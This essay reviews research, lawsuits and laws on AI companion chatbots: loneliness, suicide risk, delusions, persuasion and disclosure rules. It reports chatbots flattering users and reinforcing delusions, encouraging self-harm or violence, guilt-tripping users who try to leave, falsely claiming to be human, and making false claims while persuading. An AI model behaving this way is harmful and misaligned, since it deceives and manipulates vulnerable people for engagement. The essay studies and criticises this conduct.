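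The link is weak, though. An increase of one standard deviation in chatbot use went with a fall of only about 0.02 in well-being through lost time with people. The same follow-up survey measured all three, so it can't show which changed first. Not all the users were stuck, either, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from the same laboratory in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. This is a problem for the defenders, because these are the people companions are supposed to help most. But they may talk to chatbots because they are already having a hard time. A better test would repeat the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with committed companion users, perhaps asking them to cut down instead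 of stopping.

Using a companion chatbot for a month probably makes little difference to most people's loneliness. The evidence that years of heavy use do harm is suggestive but weak.

### How many users are in serious trouble?

The best-known figures on severe distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which gives the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations showed certain warning signs. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.

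| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers in the last column shouldn't be added together, because the same person can appear in more than one row. They also include false alarms, which matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis, and that OpenAI's software caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. OpenAI would then report 0.07%, and about 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

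Even if accurate, OpenAI's figures would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many suicidal people among them. The figures are better read as the number of people each week to whom a good or bad reply might matter very much.

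OpenAI said that its updated model gave unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less often than before. But the clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so their grades are partly a matter of opinion. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages.

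The estimates are for an older model, so we can't multiply them by the current number of users to find how many people are in trouble now.

### How agreement can feed a delusion

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. When people form strange beliefs, friends or relatives usually question those beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot may instead agree with the belief, add details and be available all night.

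A chatbot that agrees with you whether or not you are right can mislead you even if you reason sensibly. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that you have made a great discovery, and you consult honest, independent experts who are twice as likely to agree with you if you are right as if you are wrong. Each one who agrees doubles the odds in your favour, so five agreements raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, or a probability of 78%. If you consult the chatbot instead, the probability is still 10%, and it is a mistake to treat its agreement as evidence.

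*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops this idea into a formal model, in which a user who applies the rules of probability perfectly can still end up deluded. Stopping chatbots from making false statements would not necessarily solve the problem, because a chatbot could still mislead by mentioning only the true facts that favour the user's idea.

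An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, showed how easily such a chatbot can reach the public. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and later admitted that it had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard tests looked good and a sample of users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

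The most detailed evidence about actual delusions comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained about 390,000 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, and used a language model to label them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or affection. When users wrote of suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them.

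These logs show what can happen, but not how often. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues had no ordinary conversations for comparison. Chatbots may be nearly as sycophantic with people who never become deluded. If so, something about the users must also help explain these cases. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that such cases arise when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot that flatters and makes things up.

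Reports by doctors fit this account. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks of treatment had helped only a little, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. He was already delusional before that, so the chatbot may have helped keep the delusions going but is unlikely to have started them. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors also considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

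Hospital records give a rough idea of how common this is. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at a large American medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychosis in a small fraction of psychiatric patients. In 61% of these cases, the patient was having a first episode. Chatbots may be pushing some vulnerable people into illness, but first-episode patients are also often young and may simply use chatbots more. An earlier review of psychiatrists' notes, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed. Doctors don't always ask about chatbots, so they probably miss some cases.

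"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, stresses that case reports can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis. But the reports do make it reasonable to believe that a chatbot can worsen an existing delusion, as the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in 2023, before most of the cases came to light.

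### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged that they had designed the product to make children attached to it, that chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that one had urged him to "come home" to it just before he died.

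The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product. She did not decide whether it was defective or had caused the boy's death.

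No jury decided that either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. Character.AI had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. A company might do that because it thinks its product is dangerous or because it wants to avoid more lawsuits, so the decision isn't an admission about Setzer's death.

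In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in California in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its rules by bypassing safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

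Both accounts of the conversations could be largely true. A chatbot may suggest a helpline a hundred times and still be dangerous if it continues the conversation afterwards. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but not that this caused Raine's death. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but it is much harder to know whether he would have lived without it.

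More cases followed. Moore and colleagues mention seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. They also mention a December letter in which 42 state attorneys general demanded better safeguards from chatbot companies. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued it in June and British Columbia in September.

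On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated, but each filed in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

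The first of these claims is close to Scheutz's 2011 warning, except that the states accuse OpenAI of exploiting trust to gain people's time, and he was thinking more of their money. The states want penalties, damages and orders to change ChatGPT. Because they are suing under consumer protection laws, they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. Days earlier, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) had covered a report that one of these protections did not work. The courts have not yet ruled on the states' allegations.

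### When the company changes the chatbot

Some users have suffered because a company changed their chatbot. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Soon afterwards, that same month, Luka stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role play. Partners that users had talked to for months or years now turned them down with stock phrases. Some users wrote that the company had "lobotomised" their companions. Moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide helplines. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

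De Freitas and other researchers studied the episode in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users tended to see the altered chatbot as a different individual, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old one. In related experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Their grief shows how much a company can hurt its customers with a software update, but it doesn't show that the relationship was bad for them, since people also grieve for good friends.

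OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without warning. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

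GPT-4o was also the model that Adam Raine had used. Its warmth, which some people missed, is hard to separate from the agreeableness that others blamed for his death. OpenAI could not have pleased everyone, but it could control how it withdrew the model. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to a chatbot they had used for only a month. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time, it gave users two weeks' notice.

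## How far can chatbots persuade and manipulate?

A company that can change a companion's personality overnight could also change what it recommends. Chatbots are good at influencing people who talk with them directly about a subject. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moves political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot instructed to promote certain books got most people to pick one. But a chatbot that included its arguments in everyday use over two months hardly changed anyone's mind. Very little of this research involves people who are attached to the chatbot, the group Scheutz worried about.

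### Out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence in three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A comparison group talked with it about something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Among those whose evidence it argued against, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and that facts can't shift them.

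The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern because Costello and his co-authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The team's corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the main results stand. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

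In the 2024 experiments, the chatbot argued for the truth. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of the claims they checked to be true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot, and their belief in it increased when the chatbot argued for it. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less able to increase belief. A second conversation, in which the chatbot corrected its own false claims, reversed the effect.

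### Personal tailoring or a pile of facts?

Critics expected chatbots to persuade people by using what they knew about them. Fogg, for example, had warned about profiles of the appeals that work on each person. The best-known evidence for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the debaters, both human and machine, had personal information about their opponent. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where one of them did better. Without it, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human. The information did not help human debaters.

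Testing whether tailoring helped requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison and that the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate is so imprecise that tailoring could have more than doubled the odds of persuading someone or made no difference.

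A much larger set of experiments found that tailoring arguments to the individual hardly made them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Some models were given the person's starting opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on details such as age and party. Personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

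The same experiments compared several styles of argument. Chatbots told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask sympathetic questions and listen. Across the styles, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

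Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by setting chatbots against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000, but the chatbots still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the chatbot that had beaten them didn't close the gap. When the researchers made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as a human, the chatbots' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

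Slowing the chatbots down cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned also fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well understood they felt fell by about 7. So warmth was probably not the main source of the advantage, but slowing the chatbots changed several things at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the claims.

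These results concern opinions, but someone who wants to exploit people usually wants them to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by almost 20 percentage points. Arguing from facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies but still added 16 points. A mixture of all the approaches added 24. The versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Much of the effect on signing came from people who already agreed with the cause.

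The critics were therefore wrong about what changes opinions, at least in short conversations with strangers, but facts don't explain what gets people to act. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) also declined to conclude that tailoring can't work just because it had failed earlier. The tailored chatbots in these experiments had a few details about a person, while a companion chatbot may have months of private disclosures.

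### The cost in accuracy

Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to argue from facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining everything that made the others persuasive would move opinions by almost 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for an average chatbot.

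The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers ordered one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce claims runs out of good ones. In the contest with the debaters, some newer models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate.

Listeners' own judgment gives them little protection against false claims. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims someone heard and whether they thought their partner had lied. Models don't seem to hold back either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models from four leading companies never refused when researchers asked them to argue about the minimum wage or immigration.

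### Selling books

The clearest evidence on purchases comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, which would happen about 20% of the time by chance.

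| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 27% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 41% |

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias in the chatbot that openly pushed books, and only 15% did when it tried to hide what it was doing. Labels reduced the chatbot's influence slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, revealing that a chatbot had been ordered to conceal its purpose halved its influence, but an ordinary commercial label apparently does much less.

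The stakes were tiny, though. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book, about two thirds took the dollar, whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. People are easy to steer between books they barely want. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade them to make a large purchase, such as a car, but many everyday purchases are as casual as choosing one of these books.

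### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when someone tries to leave. They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, using records from two chatbots and an earlier experiment. Between 12% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest.

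The researchers then collected 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave to farewells. Although their abstract calls these "real farewells", GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
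| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37%. About a third of the manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth suggested that the companion would suffer. Others tempted the user with something to stay for, demanded an answer or described holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app, never used any of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them. Chai's low figure is surprising, because its makers had trained it to keep people talking. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies or whether they resulted from how the models were trained.

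To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. When Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.2 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. When Jessie wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. When it wrote "I exist solely for you, remember?", they stayed 42 seconds.

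The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large because people did almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The researchers also had participants say goodbye, so some may not have much wanted to leave. Curiosity kept people talking after the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, while the pushier lines provoked angry replies. Enjoyment did not account for the extra time. Guilt made no measurable difference either, perhaps because people feel they owe little to a companion they met 15 minutes earlier. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it, as Nass's students were with their computer.

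In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the app. The needy and coercive lines made them more inclined to stop using it and to warn others. The hint of one more thing did not, although it had kept people in the conversation longest. Competition may therefore discourage neediness and coercion but not the most effective tactic.

### Flattery and fraud

In the study by Shi and colleagues, participants were most likely to miss flattery when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the chatbot and doubted their own judgement. They disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was to blame for manipulative replies. Shi and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who seemed vulnerable.

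Criminals have less reason than companies to worry about keeping customers. In a romance scam, someone spends weeks winning a victim's affection by text and then asks for money or recommends a fake investment. The number of people available to type used to limit these operations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) reports, from interviews with 145 insiders, that scam organisations already use language models widely. In a small week-long trial, volunteers chatted with a language model and a human operator without knowing which was which. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's.

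In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot for romance scammers had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered Anthropic's own model, Claude, to write emotionally intelligent messages. The report is good evidence that scammers use chatbots to imitate affection, but it doesn't show how much more money they take as a result. Victims rarely find out whether a person or a program was writing to them.

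### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that experiments pay people to have conversations they would never have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against some voters' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

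Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum on the policy, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the smaller one could easily be zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But people whose conversations offered more openings to mention it were no more persuaded, so passing remarks seem to persuade weakly even when they do occur. The quiet campaign also led users to find the assistant slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it.

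The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people had last seen a quiet argument days or weeks earlier. Among those with an opening in the final 24 hours, the effect of the quiet arguments was about 0.10, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. A company could also be bolder than the researchers, or train its model to persuade instead of just instructing it to do so.

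The evidence is fairly reassuring about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that users asked whom to vote for in 0.01%. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close election, but a company would have to take a noticeable risk to produce it.

The argument is much weaker for shopping, because people looking for a book or a restaurant ask for a recommendation, whereas politics may not come up. Similarly, a companion app can try to delay users whenever they say goodbye.

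Most effects on opinion also fade, as the table shows. Velez and colleagues measured the first of these effects in a separate test, paying people to discuss social media with an assistant that favoured it.

| Study | What the chatbot changed | When researchers asked again | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | About 60% of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
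| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all of it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026, expert persuaders) | Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026, expert persuaders) | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The conspiracy result is the exception, perhaps because the chatbot answered the particular evidence behind each person's belief. Fading matters less for a purchase or a donation, because the seller or charity keeps the money even if the person's feelings later change. When chatbots and professional fundraisers sought donations for Save the Children, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to a chatbot than after a neutral chat, and 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

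### Fogg's and Scheutz's expectations

Fogg was right that computers would persuade people in areas well beyond shopping, and that their capacity to use huge volumes of data would help. But the useful data have mostly been facts about the topic under discussion, and the persuasion profiles he warned about have so far added little. He also thought persistence would give machines an advantage, but weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign that the effect grew as the arguments continued. None of these experiments tested a profile built from months of intimate conversation.

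Good evidence supports Scheutz's claim that people can respond to a machine's emotional appeals while knowing it is a machine, since Jessie's users knew they were chatting with an AI. His central expectation, that attached owners will follow a machine's recommendations more than other people do, has not been tested directly, and the indirect evidence conflicts. The promise of one more thing worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't need a bond. People who trusted the assistant in the eight-week experiment moved somewhat more than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. A direct test would give long-standing companion users the same recommendation from either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot, and count how many bought the product.

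## Safeguards adopted decades after they were proposed

American states began passing laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and a European disclosure rule took effect in August 2026, though researchers have yet to run that test. Much of what these laws require was proposed decades earlier. The table shows the number of years between each early proposal and the first law in force that dealt specifically with companion or therapy chatbots.

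| Safeguard | Early proposal | First such law in force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | A British group on robotics, 2010 | Utah, 2025 | 15 years |
| Responding to talk of suicide | Researchers who tested phone assistants, 2016 | New York, 2025 | 9 years |
| Special protection for children | Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010 | California, 2026 | 16 years |
| Keeping therapy for human therapists | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Nevada and Illinois, 2025 | 49 years |

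The counts are rough, since someone may have made each proposal earlier. They are also a little unfair to legislators, who had no reason in 2010 to regulate products that hardly anybody used. Replika went on sale in 2017, and the first of these laws came eight years later.

### Telling people that it is a machine

In September 2010, two British research councils held a retreat on robotics for engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the councils had not asked for any result, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The academics wrote five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots, and put them online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) reprinted the rules with the original commentary in *Principles of robotics*.

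Under the fourth rule, designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group did not object to robot toys that comfort people who can't keep a pet, or to robots that give an impression of intelligence. It worried that once an owner was attached, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge for them, which is close to what Scheutz warned of in 2011. The group wanted anyone who dealt with a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and see what it really was. Members found this the hardest rule to word, and they left open whether every robot should carry a bar code or appear in a public register. They offered the rules for discussion, not as laws. A voluntary British standard for robot designers incorporated them in 2016.

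In *Turing's Red Flag*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law that autonomous systems should be designed so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name comes from a British act of 1865 that required a person to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. When Walsh asked Siri whether it was human, it replied that it was an assistant and that this was all that mattered. Few people would have believed that Siri was human, but Walsh thought the answer set a dangerous precedent.

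He answered the objection that it was too early to worry by arguing that a technology is most dangerous when it is new and society has not adjusted to it. He acknowledged that robots that pretend to be human might make better companions for old people, and that the original red flag act had restricted cars more than safety required, partly to the benefit of the railways. His historical evidence was weaker. He cited Weizenbaum's secretary to support the view that people already mistake machines for humans, although by Weizenbaum's account she knew that ELIZA was a program.

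California passed a much narrower law three years later. The law firm Cooley connects it with worries about automated accounts after the 2016 election. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law, which took effect in July 2019, allows bots that disclose what they are. It does little about programs that pose as people only to keep someone company, and the criminals behind romance scams are unlikely to obey it. There is little evidence that it has changed anyone's behaviour.

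The European Union was the first to adopt something like Walsh's general rule. An expert group recommended disclosure to the European Commission in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. No single scandal prompted the rule. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to design conversational systems so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year but kept that date, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

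A company doesn't have to disclose that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception strictly where children or old people are likely to use the system. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough. One clear notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders, because users may become attached or dependent. It also wants a system to say that it is AI whenever a user asks. The guidelines cover robot pets as well as chatbots. They are not binding, and they will apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in every EU language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the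 Commission* (2026).

In the United States, Utah has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI since May 2025. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, some only at the start and others repeatedly. Washington's law goes furthest by also requiring companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to children.

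A companion app can display a notice that its characters are AI while the characters themselves claim to be human. In early November 2026 the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked characters on five companion apps whether they were human, and she quotes their replies in *The Ticker Tape*. On Character.AI, which had filed for bankruptcy protection a few weeks before, an Oscar Wilde character answered "I am quite human, I assure you". A character on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", though another on the same app admitted that it was not quite human. Characters on Nomi and Kindroid also claimed to be human, though the one on Kindroid said "mostly". Only Pi plainly replied that it was an AI.

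These were one researcher's spot checks. Phillips does not report whether the apps displayed a label at the same time, and someone who asks an Oscar Wilde chatbot the question may expect it to stay in character. Phillips works in Britain, where neither the European nor the American laws protect users. Even so, the replies are the opposite of what the Commission asks for. In many American states, a company may be able to comply by displaying a notice on the screen, even if the character beside it tells an adult that it is human.

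Nobody has yet had time to measure what these laws achieve. The experiments on labels give little reason to expect a large effect on people who already know they are using a chatbot, but a label could help those who don't.

### Responding to people who mention suicide

In 1973 John Greist and his colleagues described a computer interview that estimated psychiatric patients' risk of suicide. Those patients already had doctors, but the makers of phone assistants had to decide how to respond to users who might have nobody to help them. Early versions of Siri could respond to someone who wanted to jump off a bridge by listing nearby bridges. In 2013 Apple made Siri offer a suicide helpline.

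Adam Miner and colleagues (2016) then tested four phone assistants with statements about mental health and violence. Siri and Google Now gave a helpline when told "I want to commit suicide", but Samsung's and Microsoft's assistants did not. None gave one when told "I am depressed". Miner and colleagues urged developers and clinicians to work together on better responses. Companies evidently did not retain this lesson, since some of the chatbots that Moore and colleagues tested in 2025 made the same mistake with bridges.

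New York made such a response compulsory for companion chatbots in November 2025, the year after Sewell Setzer's death. All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues counted require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Most forbid companies from offering the chatbot in the state without one. Several also require the protocol to cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

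A referral is easy to require but may not be enough, as OpenAI's own account of Adam Raine's conversations suggests. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon therefore also require a plan for users with severe or recurring warning signs. Oregon's law calls for the steps beyond a referral to be based on clinical best practice, and Hawaii's calls for evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts. The other ten laws do not mention clinical standards, even indirectly.

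Some evidence supports doing more than giving out a crisis line number. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues (2019) studied users of a peer-support app whose messages suggested that they were in crisis. All of them got a standard referral, and some also got a short automated exchange about whatever made them reluctant to contact a crisis service, such as a fear of what would happen next. Those who got the exchange were 23% more likely to report having used a service. The trial relied on self-reports and did not measure suicides, but it tested the kind of step that a protocol could include.

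The laws will produce less useful evidence. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot is good at noticing danger, has many troubled users, or raises too many false alarms.

### Protecting children

In 2010 the Sharkeys asked whether existing laws were adequate to protect children from too much robot care. Italy's data protection authority, the first regulator to act against a companion app, used an existing law. It issued an order against Replika in February 2023, after press reports and tests in which the chatbot gave children unsuitable replies. The app had asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block those who said they were under age. In April 2025 the authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a valid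 legal basis for using people's data, and that the age checks it had since added were still deficient.

The Italian case shows that a regulator with general powers can act faster than a legislature. The order probably contributed to the changes at Replika, but much of the harm fell on adults who lost their chatbot partners, and the later finding suggests that children could still use the app. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into several companies whose chatbots children use as companions, according to Fortune (2025). Kentucky has also sued Character.AI. Phillips reports that the state's attorney general accused the company of subjecting children to an "uncontrolled experiment".

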